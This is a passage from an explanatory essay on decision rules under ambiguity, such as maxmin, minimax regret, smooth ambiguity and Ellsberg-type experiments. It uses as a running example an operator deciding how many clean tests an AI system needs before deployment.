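Halpern and Leung's rule uses their weighted sets of priors. When evidence arrives, the person multiplies each prior's weight by the probability of the evidence under that prior, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. She also updates each prior as usual. To judge an option, she multiplies its expected regret under each prior by that prior's weight and takes the largest result. She picks the option with the smallest such value.

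The operator could apply this without beta priors, by letting every possible failure rate be a separate member of her set with an initial weight of 1. After 1,000 clean tests, a rate of p has weight (1 − p)^1000. A rate of 1 in 2,000 keeps a weight of 0.61, while a rate of 1 in 500 falls to 0.135 and a rate of 1 in 100 to about 0.00004. For a single task, the weighted regret of deploying is

799 × p × (1 − p)^1000

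which is largest at a rate of about 1 in 1,000, where it is 0.29. The weighted regret of holding back is 1, from a rate of zero, so she deploys. Without the weights, she would have had to consider a system that always fails, and the possible regret of 799 would have stopped her however many tests she ran.

Weighting the priors in this way removes belief inertia without limiting how strong they can be. Unlike a rule that discards priors below some threshold, it doesn't require the operator to choose a threshold. If the failure rate is stable, the weights eventually concentrate on the true rate, and the decision rule then agrees with expected utility. Halpern and Leung warn that this way of updating is appropriate only when the same process produces all the observations. An operator who replaces the system's underlying model halfway through the tests could not use it on the combined record.

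With equal initial weights, however, the rule permits deployment surprisingly early, after 294 clean tests, when an operator with a uniform prior would still expect to lose 1.70 per task. This is because the rule compares the regret of holding back a perfect system, which keeps its full weight, with the regret of deploying less reliable systems, which have already lost much of theirs. The operator could start with lower weights on very good systems, but she would have to defend them much as she would a prior.

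### Rules that allow more than one option

Some rules do not always pick a single option. Levi favoured E-admissibility, which permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. Deploying is best under the uniform prior and holding back is best under the more pessimistic ones, so both are E-admissible.

Maximality, which Walley used, instead rejects an option only if a single other option is better under every prior. Neither deploying nor holding back is better than the other under every prior, so maximality rejects neither. Troffaes shows that the two rules always agree when there are only two options, but can disagree when there are more.

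His example is a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Three of the options pay as follows.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| C | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Option C is maximal, since neither A nor B is better than C for every probability in the range. It is not E-admissible, because at each probability either A or B is better than C. Maxmin picks C. But choosing A with probability 20% and B with probability 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.40 whatever the probability of heads, so this mixture is better than C under every prior. Troffaes takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality. If the mixture were available, maxmin would choose it over C too.

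An advantage of these permissive rules is that a smaller set of priors never allows more options, so the operator can only narrow her choice as she learns. Maxmin, however, usually selects one option even when the set contains every possible prior.

The usual complaint against the permissive rules is that they may fail to settle which option to choose. Williamson argues that this leads to paralysis, and that the paralysis reveals a fault in representing belief with sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that sets were partly meant to represent cases in which a person cannot compare her options, so a theory that leaves them incomparable is working as intended.

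That is a fair defence of sets as a description of belief, but it is less helpful to an operator who has to decide whether to deploy. With s = 2, both rules permit her either to deploy or to hold back after any number of clean tests from 0 to 1,598. She could even deploy an untested system, because under some prior in the set its expected failure rate is close to zero. She could add a second rule to choose among the permitted options, and Levi allowed people to consider the worst outcomes at that point. But if the second rule is maxmin, she holds back for the same reason as before.

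### What each rule requires in tests

The operator's decision depends on both the set of priors and the decision rule. The table shows how many clean tests she would need before deploying under each rule. The minimax regret results use the prior-by-prior comparison.

| Rule | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 800 | 1,599 |
| Hurwicz, 0.75 weight on the worst case | 600 | 1,199 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 400 | 799 |
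| Minimax regret | 400 | 799 |
| E-admissibility or maximality, deployment permitted | 0 | 0 |
| E-admissibility or maximality, deployment required | 800 | 1,599 |

Replacing maxmin with minimax regret halves the number of tests required before deployment, and so does reducing s from 2 to 1. An observer who knew only that an operator had deployed after 800 clean tests could not tell whether she had used maxmin with s = 1, minimax regret with s = 2, or a single uniform prior.

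An operator with s = 2 who uses minimax regret is no more cautious than one with the uniform prior, which weakens the idea that using a set of priors is cautious in itself. To predict the decision from a safety report, a reader needs to know the decision rule as well as the range of failure rates.

### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff and colleagues' model gives every prior some influence and lets the operator choose how much to dislike ambiguity. She needs a list of candidate probability models and a second-order prior over them. She first works out the expected utility of an option under each model. She then transforms these expected utilities with a function φ and averages the results using the second-order prior:

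V = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u] ) ]

Here u is her utility, π is one of the candidate models and μ is the second-order prior. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ curves so that losses matter more than equal gains, she dislikes uncertainty about which model is right. The shape of u describes her attitude to risk, and the shape of φ describes her attitude to ambiguity.

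Take the earlier example with only two candidate failure rates, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500, at which deployment is worth +0.6 and −0.6 per task. After 1,000 clean tests, the operator who started with equal weights puts 82% on the lower rate. Klibanoff and colleagues show that constant ambiguity aversion corresponds to

φ(x) = −(1/a) × e^(−ax)

where a larger a means more aversion. For each value of a, the table gives the sure amount per task that she would consider as good as deploying.

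| Ambiguity aversion a | Value of deployment |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary expected utility) | +0.38 |
| 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | +0.08 |
| 3 | −0.07 |
| 10 | −0.43 |
| Without limit | −0.60 |

She deploys if a is below about 2.5. As a grows, her answer approaches that of maxmin over the two models, which Klibanoff and colleagues treat as the case of infinite ambiguity aversion. An operator certain that the failure rate was 0.00077 would value deployment at +0.38 for any a. The smooth rule therefore distinguishes these two operators, whom ordinary expected utility treats alike.

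The gradual response is an advantage over maxmin, because an extra model with very little weight usually has very little effect unless a is large. But the rule needs a second-order prior, which advocates of sets had hoped to avoid. Her suspicious colleague, who began with a different second-order prior, would hold back even with no ambiguity aversion.

The effect of a also depends on the size of the decision. Suppose she applies φ to the total utility of a deployment, with a = 0.001. This is equivalent to a = 1 in the table for 1,000 tasks, so she deploys, but to a = 10 for 10,000 tasks, so she does not deploy. She may think larger deployments call for more caution, but she should know that the formula has this effect before copying a value of a from another project.

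Economists have also disagreed about the foundations of the smooth ambiguity model. Klibanoff and colleagues used preferences over bets on which model is correct, and assumed that people treat those bets as ordinary expected-utility maximisers would. Such bets can be hard to settle, because the correct model can't be observed directly. Larry Epstein criticised the theory in 2010 with thought experiments similar to Ellsberg's. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to him, argues that the theory handles his cases naturally and that they show its strengths compared with maxmin.

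In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) derived the formula from preferences over ordinary acts, in the special case where a person believes that enough data would reveal the true model. This assumption fits a stable failure rate on a known mix of tasks. It fits less well if the operator is unsure how the test tasks relate to the tasks in use, because she could not learn this from any number of further tests of the same kind.

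### Higher stakes and wider sets

People often want stronger evidence for a more important decision. None of the above rules for sets of priors requires this by itself. If an operator using maxmin with s = 2 would refuse to deploy for a million tasks, she would also refuse to deploy for ten.

In 2013 the decision theorist Brian Hill proposed a rule in which the set of priors depends on the stakes. A person has a series of sets, each inside the next, and is more confident in the wider sets because they rule out less. The higher the stakes, the wider the set she uses. She then applies maxmin to that set.

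For example, the operator might use beta priors with strengths up to 1 for a trial of 1,000 tasks and up to 2 for a deployment of a million. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst value per task is +0.20 for the trial and −0.60 for the full deployment, so she runs the trial but does not yet deploy fully. Many organisations introduce systems in roughly this way, and Hill's rule can justify it without assuming that utility curves with the size of the loss.

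The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed an earlier version of the idea. A person ranks probability distributions by how reliable her information makes them, sets aside those that are not reliable enough, and applies maxmin to the rest. Hill later made the standard of reliability depend on the stakes.

His rule separates belief from caution more clearly than maxmin does. The series of sets describes what the operator believes and how firmly, while the match between stakes and sets describes how cautious she is. But she has to choose both, and the test results do not determine the match. She must also decide what counts as one decision. If she divides a deployment of a million tasks into 1,000 batches, each batch has low stakes, and the rule may permit every batch even though it would reject the whole deployment. Dividing the deployment has an advantage if she can stop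 after the first few failures, but if she commits to all the batches at the start, it changes only how the decision is described.

### A simulated maintenance problem

A simulation can show how these methods behave when the right answer is known. In *A Comparison Between a Frequentist, Bayesian and Imprecise Bayesian Approach*, Fischer (2023) used a pump that occasionally develops a defect, which later causes a breakdown unless an inspection finds it first. An inspection takes the pump out of service for 0.4 days and a breakdown for 28. The engineer has to choose a time between inspections that balances the time lost to inspections against the time lost to breakdowns.

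The engineer knew how often defects appeared, but knew only that they turned into breakdowns at a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 per month. The true rate in the simulation was 0.09, which made an interval of 47.8 days best for keeping the pump running. Fischer generated 1,000 failure times and gave each method larger and larger portions of them.

The frequentist method used the rate that best fitted the data. The single-prior method used a uniform prior over the possible rates. For the imprecise method, Fischer used four priors, each uniform over a different quantity, such as the rate itself or the average delay before a breakdown. Such priors disagree with each other, which is an old problem with the principle of indifference, and Fischer used this disagreement to build the set. He applied E-admissibility, so the method returned every interval that was best under at least one of the four priors.

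| Failures recorded | Frequentist (days) | Uniform prior (days) | Range from four priors (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | 72.1 | 51.7 to no inspections |
| 2 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 51.5 to 118.6 |
| 10 | 45.6 | 52.9 | 49.1 to 61.1 |
| 60 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 48.6 to 52.0 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 47.5 to 47.8 |

The methods agreed when there was plenty of data, but with little data the uniform prior and the frequentist method both gave intervals far from the best one. Over four years in six factories, the interval from the uniform prior would have caused 9.8 more days of downtime than the best interval if the engineer had no data, and 5.6 more days if she had two recorded failures. With two failures, the frequentist interval would have caused 3.3 more days than the best interval. The frequentist method did better than the uniform prior in every sample up to 60 failures, but Fischer noted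 that showing it is better in general would take many repeated simulations.

Fischer mainly defended the wide ranges. He argued that a single-prior method gives an interval of 72.1 days with no sign that it is based on almost no evidence, whereas a range that extends to never inspecting shows the engineer that more data are needed. He acknowledged that a competent statistician would notice how spread out the posterior was, but pointed out that the spread isn't used to choose the interval.

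The simulation supports this less strongly than it might seem to. The imprecise method never had to choose an inspection interval, so Fischer could not score its downtime. An engineer who had to set a schedule that day would need another rule, such as maxmin or minimax regret, which might have done better or worse than the uniform prior. An engineer with a single prior could also have calculated the value of more data, as the operator could for system A.

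The ranges were also less reliable than their width suggests. The best interval, 47.8 days, lay outside the range in every sample smaller than 1,000 failures, including the sample with no data, where the range had no upper limit. This happened because the true rate was close to the highest the engineer considered possible, and the expected rate under all four priors was lower. An engineer can see from a set of priors that its members disagree, but not whether they are all wrong in the same direction. An operator whose priors all came from earlier versions of her system would have the same problem if the new version failed more often than any of them.

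## Ellsberg's urns and the experiments that followed

Maxmin and its rivals are proposed rules for choosing with a set of priors. Economists and psychologists have run experiments to test whether people actually choose in these ways. Most of the experiments are versions of two problems Ellsberg described in 1961.

### Two urns

One urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls. A second urn also holds 100 balls, each black or white, but the player does not know how many are black. She wins €100 if she draws the colour she has bet on. She chooses an urn for a bet on black and then an urn for a bet on white. About 60% of people choose the 50:50 urn both times, according to Eichberger and Pirner (2018) in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space*.

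Suppose that such a player had a single probability p of drawing black from the unknown urn.

- She prefers the 50:50 urn for the bet on black, so 0.5 > p.
- She also prefers it for the bet on white, so 0.5 > 1 − p, which means that p > 0.5.

No value of p satisfies both conditions. A dislike of risk does not explain her choices either. Every bet pays €100 or nothing, so anyone who prefers €100 to nothing should just want the best chance of winning.

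Maxmin accounts for the choices. If her set of priors allows any p between 0.3 and 0.7, the worst case for a bet on black from the unknown urn is p = 0.3, and the worst case for a bet on white is p = 0.7. Either way, her worst-case chance of winning is 0.3. The 50:50 urn gives her a 0.5 chance under every prior, so she prefers it for both bets. She judges the two bets on the unknown urn by different priors from her set, which someone with only one prior cannot do.

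A player whose p is exactly 0.5 has no preference between the urns, and she might pick the 50:50 urn twice just to break the tie. Some experimenters therefore make the known urn slightly worse, for example by using 49 winning balls instead of 50. Anyone with a single prior should then prefer the unknown urn for at least one colour.

### Three colours

Ellsberg's other problem uses only one urn. In the version that Oechssler and Roomets (2014) describe in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, the urn holds 30 balls. Ten are green, and the other 20 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Four bets are possible, each with a prize of $1.

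| Bet | Green | Blue | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On green | $1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| On blue | 0 | $1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Against green | 0 | $1 | $1 | 2/3 |
| Against blue | $1 | 0 | $1 | 1/3 to 1 |

Many people would rather bet on green than on blue, and also rather bet against green than against blue. Let b be a person's probability of drawing blue. If she prefers to bet on green, b is below 1/3. If she also prefers to bet against green, 2/3 is more than 1 − b, so b is above 1/3. Again no single prior fits both choices. Under maxmin she compares the lowest chances, shown in the last column. For bets on a colour, these are 1/3 for green and 0 for blue. For bets against a colour, they are 2/3 for green and 1/3 for blue, so she makes both of the common choices.

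These choices break Savage's sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, bets on green and on blue both lose, and bets against green and against blue both win, so yellow should make no difference to which bet in a pair is better. Pawitan and Lee illustrate the principle with the same four bets on a three-horse race, where the third horse seems plainly irrelevant to a choice between the other two. In the urn, however, yellow affects how much the player knows about the chance of winning, because the chance of blue is unknown but the chance of blue or yellow is exactly 2/3.

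### Pessimism and ambiguity aversion

The same reasoning applies to failure rates. Suppose a long record shows that tool A fails on 10% of tasks, and nobody has tested tool B. An operator who chooses tool A may expect tool B to fail more often. A single pessimistic prior would explain her choice, so it is not evidence of ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances that produces a pattern of choices no single prior can explain.

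To find out which it is, an experimenter could offer her a prize for picking a tool that fails on its next task. A pessimist should now pick tool B, because she thinks it is more likely to fail, but an ambiguity-averse operator may pick tool A again.

| Operator's opinion of tool B | Tool chosen when success wins | Tool chosen when failure wins |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior, expected failure rate 5% | B | A |
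| Single prior, expected failure rate 20% | A | B |
| Maxmin, range of 5% to 20% | A | A |

For the maxmin operator, a bet on success has a worst-case chance of winning of 80% with tool B and 90% with tool A. For a bet on failure, the worst-case chances are 5% with tool B and 10% with tool A.

The test works only if she has no other stake in the tools. If she already relies on tool B, a bet on its failure acts as insurance, and she might take it even though she dislikes ambiguity. Real deployment decisions usually include no bet on failure, so when an organisation turns down an untested AI system, an observer cannot tell from that decision alone whether the organisation was pessimistic or ambiguity averse.

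### How many people avoid ambiguity

Oechssler and Roomets collected 40 experiments on Ellsberg's problems. The share of participants who avoided ambiguity ranged from 8% to 93%, with a median of 58.5%. In the studies that ruled out mere tie-breaking, the average was 51.2%. The wide range suggests that the details of an experiment matter a great deal.

One possible explanation is that participants suspect the experimenter of filling the urn so that they will lose. Oechssler and Roomets call this strategic ambiguity, as opposed to mechanical ambiguity, which comes from a process that nobody controls. An operator faces some strategic ambiguity when a vendor has chosen which test results to show her.

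To remove it, the experimenters had students hammer nails into a board at the start of the session, before the students knew what it was for. The experimenters then fitted the board into a frame. Rubber balls dropped in at the top would bounce off the nails into bags, and the number in each bag would determine how many of an urn's marbles were blue and how many were yellow. Nobody, including the experimenters, could predict the result.

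The urn held 30 marbles, of which 9 were green. Each student chose once between betting on green and betting on one of the other colours, with a prize of €6. A student who thought blue and yellow equally likely would have given each a 35% chance, compared with 30% for green. Even so, 45.5% of 121 students bet on green. A comparison group of 53 students did not see the machine and were told only that the mix was unknown, and 37.7% of them bet on green. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so suspicion does not seem to explain much of the effect.

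The students' reasons make the result less clear. Of the 75 who bet on green in these two groups, 40 said green was safer. Most of the others said they had chosen at random or by intuition, or that the colours were equally likely, a belief that should have led them to bet on the other colour. When the experimenters put in 11 green marbles, so that green had the better chance, 24% of a further 63 students still bet against it, and none of them said they liked ambiguity. Some choices that look like ambiguity aversion may therefore be guesses.

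Other experiments may understate ambiguity aversion. Many ask each participant for several decisions and then pay her for one of them at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* examines how this can hide the aversion. If a participant bets on black from the unknown urn in one decision and on white from the same urn in another, and a fair coin determines which bet counts, the two bets hedge each other and she faces no ambiguity. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, cite evidence that random payment roughly halves measured ambiguity aversion.

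### Compound lotteries

A person might avoid the unknown urn because she finds it hard to combine chances. In a compound lottery, one random draw determines the odds of another. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an urn holds only black balls or only white ones. The chance of drawing black is one half, the same as for a 50:50 urn. Every chance is known, so someone who still prefers the 50:50 urn is not avoiding ambiguity.

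Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, compared how much participants valued bets on four urns: one with known odds, one with unknown odds and two with compound lotteries. He found that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries were tightly associated. One group treated a compound lottery as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall chance of winning, and was also neutral about ambiguity. The other participants fell into two groups, whose choices linked ambiguity and compound lotteries in different ways.

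If this link is as close as Halevy found, much apparent ambiguity aversion could come from difficulty multiplying and adding probabilities. Later evidence for the link is weaker. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found that most of their ambiguity-neutral participants did not treat compound lotteries as equal to simple ones. Among all participants who did, almost a quarter were not neutral about ambiguity, and they all came from the more quantitatively skilled part of the sample. They could do the arithmetic, so a failure to do it is unlikely to explain their choices.

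*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports an experiment with students and policy makers in which most participants combined known probabilities correctly when the probabilities were simple enough. Attitudes to ambiguity and to two-layered uncertainty were again related, but the relation was much stronger when participants had to judge the upper layer themselves than when they knew its odds. An operator who is uncertain about a failure rate also has to judge the upper layer herself, by supplying her own probabilities for the possible rates.

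The operator who puts 82% probability on the lower of two failure rates may dislike the system only because she has not combined the rates into one chance of failure. If so, a report that gives the combined chance might change her mind. It would not change the mind of someone who understands the calculation but objects to relying on the 82%.

### Losses and unlikely events

In Ellsberg's own problems, people try to win a prize, and the bets with known odds have at least a one-in-three chance of winning. An operator who deploys an AI system mostly worries about an unlikely loss. People's attitudes to ambiguity seem to depend on both how likely the outcome is and whether it is a gain or a loss.

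Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen's survey of experiments found that people tended to avoid ambiguity about moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and to prefer it for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same fourfold pattern with bets on stock indices. One possible explanation is that a person with a 10% chance of winning can hope that an unknown chance is better, while a person with a 10% chance of losing can fear that it is worse.

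Earlier experimenters had used different methods for different kinds of bet, so Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested all four in the same way. Their 501 participants each started with €20 and saw only one kind of bet. The bet depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100, with either two or ten possible colours. Each participant picked a colour before hearing the rules, so that nobody could rig the bag against her. She then chose between a bag with unknown proportions and one in which the chance of drawing her colour was exactly 50% or 10%.

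They also measured the strength of each preference by asking participants to choose between the unknown bag and a series of known chances. By this measure, between 63% and 78% of each group were close to neutral. The table shows how many people chose the unknown bag.

| Bet | Pattern in earlier studies | Everyone | People not close to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of gaining €20 | Avoid ambiguity | 38.9% | 15.4% |
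| 50% chance of losing €20 | Prefer ambiguity | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of gaining €20 | Prefer ambiguity | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | Avoid ambiguity | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The unlikely loss is the closest of these bets to an AI failure, and it gave the most confusing result. Most people chose the unknown bag, contrary to the earlier studies. But only 7 of the 25 people who were not close to neutral chose it, compared with 39 of the 48 who were. People with no preference at all should have split about evenly. Kocher and colleagues note that people with a weak preference can also pass their test for neutrality, so perhaps most people slightly preferred the unknown chance of a loss and a minority strongly disliked it, but 25 people are too few to settle this.

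Deploying a system also earns money when it works, so it combines a likely gain with an unlikely loss. Kocher and colleagues included a bet like this, with a 90% chance of gaining €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10, and found that the results depended on how they asked. When people chose directly between the known and unknown versions, 58% took the unknown one, which was not significantly different from half. When the same people compared the unknown version with a series of known chances, the typical participant treated it as equivalent to a known 12% chance of losing, which indicates ambiguity aversion.

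An operator's losses are also much less likely than 10%. According to *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, several earlier tests of unlikely events used probabilities between 10% and 30%. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of failure per task, a hundredth of the lowest probability in that range. Losing €20 that the experimenter has just handed over is also a poor substitute for a failure that costs as much as 800 successful tasks earn. According to the same article, unlikely ambiguous events became less attractive to people who had experienced them, so an operator who has run the system may react differently from someone who has only read a description of it.

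### Insurers

Insurers are a useful comparison because pricing unlikely losses is their job. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Robin Hogarth, Howard Kunreuther and their colleagues asked actuaries and underwriters what premiums they would charge for hypothetical risks. On average, they wanted a higher premium when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when they knew it.

An insurer with a single prior could also have reason to charge more when the chance of a claim is uncertain, even though this looks like ambiguity aversion. Suppose she sells 10,000 policies at 12 units each, and every claim costs 1,000, so she breaks even at 120 claims. If each policy has a known 1% chance of a claim, she expects about 100 claims and has only about a 2% chance of a loss. If the chance is either 0.5% or 1.5% for every policy, and she thinks both equally likely, she still expects 100 claims on average.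 But the actual number will be about 50 or about 150, so she has roughly a 50% chance of a loss.

If a large loss could ruin her, ordinary expected utility would justify a higher premium. The extra risk comes from selling many policies that share one unknown rate, so a better test would have her price a single small policy that she will never sell again. The chance of a claim is then 1% in both cases, so a higher price for the ambiguous policy would be harder to explain with a single prior.

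Kocher and colleagues point out that many economic models, including some of insurance, assume that everyone dislikes ambiguity in every situation. Their results suggest that such a model could mispredict the customer's behaviour, because she too faces an unlikely loss.

### A choice that the theories forbid

If people choose the known urn because they follow maxmin or a similar rule, they should stop when another option offers at least as good a chance of winning whatever the unknown urn holds. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested this prediction in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* by slightly changing the two-urn problem.

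Their known urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and their unknown urn held 100 balls, each green or yellow. A participant could bet $10 on white, green or yellow. Before the bet took effect, she would see the experimenter draw a ball from the unknown urn, put it back, and draw again. She had to say in advance which bet she would want after each of the four possible results: two greens, two yellows, green then yellow, or yellow then green.

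Consider what happens after one ball of each colour. A participant could plan to bet on white in both cases, which gives her a 49% chance of winning. She could instead plan to bet on the colour that came up first. Green then yellow is exactly as likely as yellow then green, whatever the urn holds, so this plan makes her equally likely to bet on either colour. If a share g of the balls are green, her chance of winning after a mixed result is

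½ × g + ½ × (1 − g) = ½

The 50% chance does not depend on g, so she faces no ambiguity and does better than she would by betting on white. Maxmin, the smooth rule and most other well-known theories of ambiguity aversion therefore rule out the plan to bet on white after both mixed results. If a maxmin participant's set of priors includes every possible mix, she would always bet on the first colour or always bet on the second.

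Of the 27 participants, 18 chose a plan that these theories forbid. The most popular plan, chosen by 13 participants, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows and on white after a mixed result. Only 3 chose one of the plans that maxmin recommends. Kuzmics and colleagues also asked participants how they would have bet without the two draws. Of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would still have bet on white. The same people seem to make both the ordinary Ellsberg choice and the forbidden one, probably for the same reason.

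That is a problem for anyone who uses the ordinary choice as evidence for maxmin. The obvious reply is that the participants did not notice the better plan, which takes some thought to find. Kuzmics and colleagues answer that few real decisions are as simple as Ellsberg's, so a useful theory should also apply to somewhat complex ones. Their sample was also small, and the 95% interval for the share of people who choose a forbidden plan runs from 46% to 83%, but even 46% is far above the zero that the theories allow.

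Kuzmics and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and Yao (2017) that needs less planning. A participant chooses between an urn with equal numbers of white and red balls and an urn with an unknown mix. She draws two balls from the urn she chose, putting the first back before drawing the second. She wins a prize if the first ball is white and another if the second is red. On average she wins one prize with either urn, but the number of prizes varies most when the colours are equally common. Someone who dislikes risk should therefore pick the unknown urn, whether or not she dislikes ambiguity. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 27% and 52% of participants made choices that the standard theories rule out.

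These results don't establish how people make such choices. They may follow a rule of thumb, such as taking a known chance whenever one is available, without working out what the unknown chance implies. An operator who follows that rule might reject an untested tool even if combining it with a cheap backup system were guaranteed to work better than her current tool.

### Many choices from each person

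One or two choices are weak evidence of which theory fits a particular person. Dembo and colleagues used data from a 2014 experiment by Ahn and co-authors, in which each of 154 participants made 50 decisions. In each decision, a participant divided her budget between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. She knew that one particular account had a 1/3 chance of paying out, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. The prices of the accounts changed from one decision to the next.

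She could avoid ambiguity by putting equal amounts in the two unknown accounts, since her payout would then be the same whichever one paid. A person with a single prior would usually want more in the cheaper one.

Dembo and colleagues scored how well each theory fit each person's choices. The score measures how far they would have to shrink the person's budgets before her choices became consistent with the theory. A score of 1 means the choices fit perfectly, and a score of 0.9 means she in effect wasted up to 10% of her budget by the theory's standards.

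They compared two main theories. One uses a set of priors and the Hurwicz rule, which weighs the worst case against the best. The other uses a single prior that gives each account a 1/3 chance, but does not require people to maximise expected utility. The set of priors fitted 42.9% of participants better, the single prior fitted 44.8% better, and the two theories tied for the rest.

| Theory | Participants scoring above 0.9 |
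|---|---|
| Expected utility with a single prior | 28.6% |
| The better of the two main theories for each person | 50.0% |
| Any theory in a broad class with several priors | 68.2% |

Ambiguity therefore affects how some people choose, but no theory describes everyone. Choosing the better theory for each person raised the average score by 0.038 over expected utility, a fairly small gain. Much of the misfit was unrelated to ambiguity. Only 20 of the 154 participants made choices that were perfectly consistent with a sensible ranking of the options, and choices fitted expected utility about as well as in a similar experiment where participants knew all three chances.

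Most participants who did respond to ambiguity were less cautious than maxmin implies. Their best-fitting weights on the worst case clustered just above 0.5, whereas maxmin uses a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.55 and the imprecise beta model at s = 2, the operator would need 879 clean tests before deploying at a failure cost of 800, compared with 1,599 under maxmin. This comparison is rough, because a heavier weight on the worst case and a narrower set of priors can also fit the same choices.

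### Algorithms and AI

None of these experiments used an AI system's accuracy as the unknown chance, so applying their results to the operator is an extrapolation. The board of nails experiment comes closest in one respect, because its odds depended on a machine that nobody had tested. But the students were not relying on the machine to do a job well, as an operator relies on an AI system.

An experiment with AI would also have to account for people's attitudes to machines. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people often became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when it outperformed a human forecaster. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It differs from ambiguity aversion because people who had seen the algorithm work knew more about its accuracy than those who had not, yet liked it less.

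To separate ambiguity aversion from a general attitude to machines, an experimenter could begin with a human reviewer and an AI system that both have a known error rate of 10%. Suppose a participant would pay 2 units to use the human instead of the AI system. Both error rates are known, so she must either dislike relying on machines or disbelieve the stated rate. Suppose she would also pay 5 units to use the same human instead of an AI system whose error rate nobody knows. Her general attitude to machines may account for 2 of the 5 units. The other 3 could come from ambiguity aversion or from a belief that the untested system makes more errors than the tested one.

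A bet on failure would help tell these apart. The experimenter could offer her a prize that she wins if the AI system she chooses makes an error on its next task. If she thinks the untested system is more likely to make an error, she should choose it for this bet. If she would give up part of the prize to bet on the tested system instead, pessimism about the untested one cannot explain the extra 3 units.

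## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Many people avoid ambiguity in Ellsberg's problems, but a common choice can be a common mistake. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, gave 708 people, a nationally representative American sample, a choice between a bet with a known chance of winning and an ambiguous bet that always gave a larger chance. This is possible because some ambiguous bets have a guaranteed minimum. For example, if a share g of an urn's balls are green and the rest are yellow, two balls drawn with replacement have the same colour with probability

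g² + (1 − g)²

which is at least 1/2 whatever g is. Betting on a match is therefore always better than a known 49% chance. In the experiment, 55% of people preferred the known chance, and Jabarian and Lazarus found that misunderstanding was not the main reason.

Those people gave up a better chance of winning, which is hard to defend. It is less clear whether avoiding the unknown urn is a mistake in Ellsberg's own problems, because which urn is better depends on what the unknown one holds. An operator who holds back an AI system because its failure rate is ambiguous needs some argument that her caution is reasonable, since the fact that many people avoid ambiguity is only weak evidence that they are right to.

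### What people choose after hearing the arguments

One way to test whether a choice is a mistake is to explain the objection to the person who made it and see whether she changes her mind. Ellsberg tried this informally on economists and statisticians. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed Savage's axioms, or said they would. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to violate them but felt guilty about it. Others still wanted to violate them after thinking it through, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him.

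Savage had reacted differently to an earlier problem from the French economist Maurice Allais, in which people know all the chances. Pawitan and Lee present Allais's problem as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
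| D | 0 | $2,500,000 | 0 |

People tend to prefer A to B, and D to C. But A pays the same as B on tickets 12 to 100, and C pays the same as D. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Anyone who ignores tickets on which both options pay the same should therefore choose A and C, or B and D. Savage first chose A and D, then switched from D to C and wrote that he had corrected an error. Pawitan and Lee point out that he could have become consistent by switching from A to B instead.

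In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave Allais's problem to 29 people, showed each of them an argument against their choice, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the sure-thing principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and nobody won real money, but a recent repeat with 147 people and real payments had a similar result. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after reading the arguments, although 32 of the 60 people who began by breaking it switched to obeying it, and 33 of the 87 who began by obeying it switched to breaking it.

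In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favourable to Savage. They asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% chose the sure-thing principle, but three quarters of those people then broke it. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, 34% of those who had broken it changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle. People may like a rule more in the abstract than when they see what it requires of them.

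These later experiments used known chances, so they bear only indirectly on ambiguity. Kenneth MacCrimmon tested Ellsberg's problems on 35 business executives in 1968. *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences* (Camerer and Weber, 1992) reports that only 10% of them made Ellsberg's choices, although almost half avoided ambiguity when deciding whether to invest in countries with no historical record to go on. Reading arguments for and against Ellsberg's choices did not change what they chose.

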